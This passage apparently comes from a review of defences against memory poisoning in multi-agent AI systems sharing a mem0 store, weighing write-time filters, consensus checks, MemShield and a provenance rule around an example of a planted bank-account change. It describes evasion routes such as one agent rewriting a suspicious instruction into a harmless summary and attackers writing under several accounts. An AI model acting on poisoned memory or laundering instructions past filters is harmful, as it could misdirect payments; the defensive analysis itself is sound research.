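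The test of usefulness covered only two kinds of legitimate action, so it doesn't show how often the gate would delay work in a real office. If Northgate really changes its bank account, someone with authority has to confirm the new number before the agent can pay. Many companies already require this confirmation when bank details change, and it is easier to justify for payments than for every entry in memory.

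### Several writers, and tests on mem0

A filter that checks entries before they are written protects a shared store only if every agent's entries pass through it. In the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, content from tools and other agents did more harm than content from users. One agent can also make the next agent's filter less effective by rewriting a suspicious instruction as a harmless-sounding summary. AM-Sentry's second policy gives the user's statements the full score for origin and scores internal emails at 0.8. These scores suit a personal assistant, but in a team's memory a malicious colleague would get them too.

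Checks that compare entries depend on who wrote them. A-MemGuard's consensus check offers little protection if one person can write most of the related entries. MemShield can detect such a person, but an attacker with several accounts can write under different names, and entries that honest agents copy at different times may not look coordinated.

Louck's rule is better suited to systems with several agents, because authority depends on where the information came from, not on which agent wrote it down. The research agent could pass on Northgate's new account number without giving that number the authority to direct a payment. The rule works only if every agent and the store preserve the information's origin. Like permission designs, it doesn't stop a colleague who misuses real authority.

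Few of these defences have been tested on mem0. Bhowmik measured cost on mem0 but included no attacks. Torres and colleagues measured both attacks and usefulness on mem0, but with only one user and attackers who didn't adapt. Louck showed that a provenance record kept outside mem0 survives when mem0 rewrites an entry. A company that lets many agents write to one mem0 store would therefore have to test its own combination of filters, labels and checks, using both honest entries from its own work and attacks written to defeat those defences.
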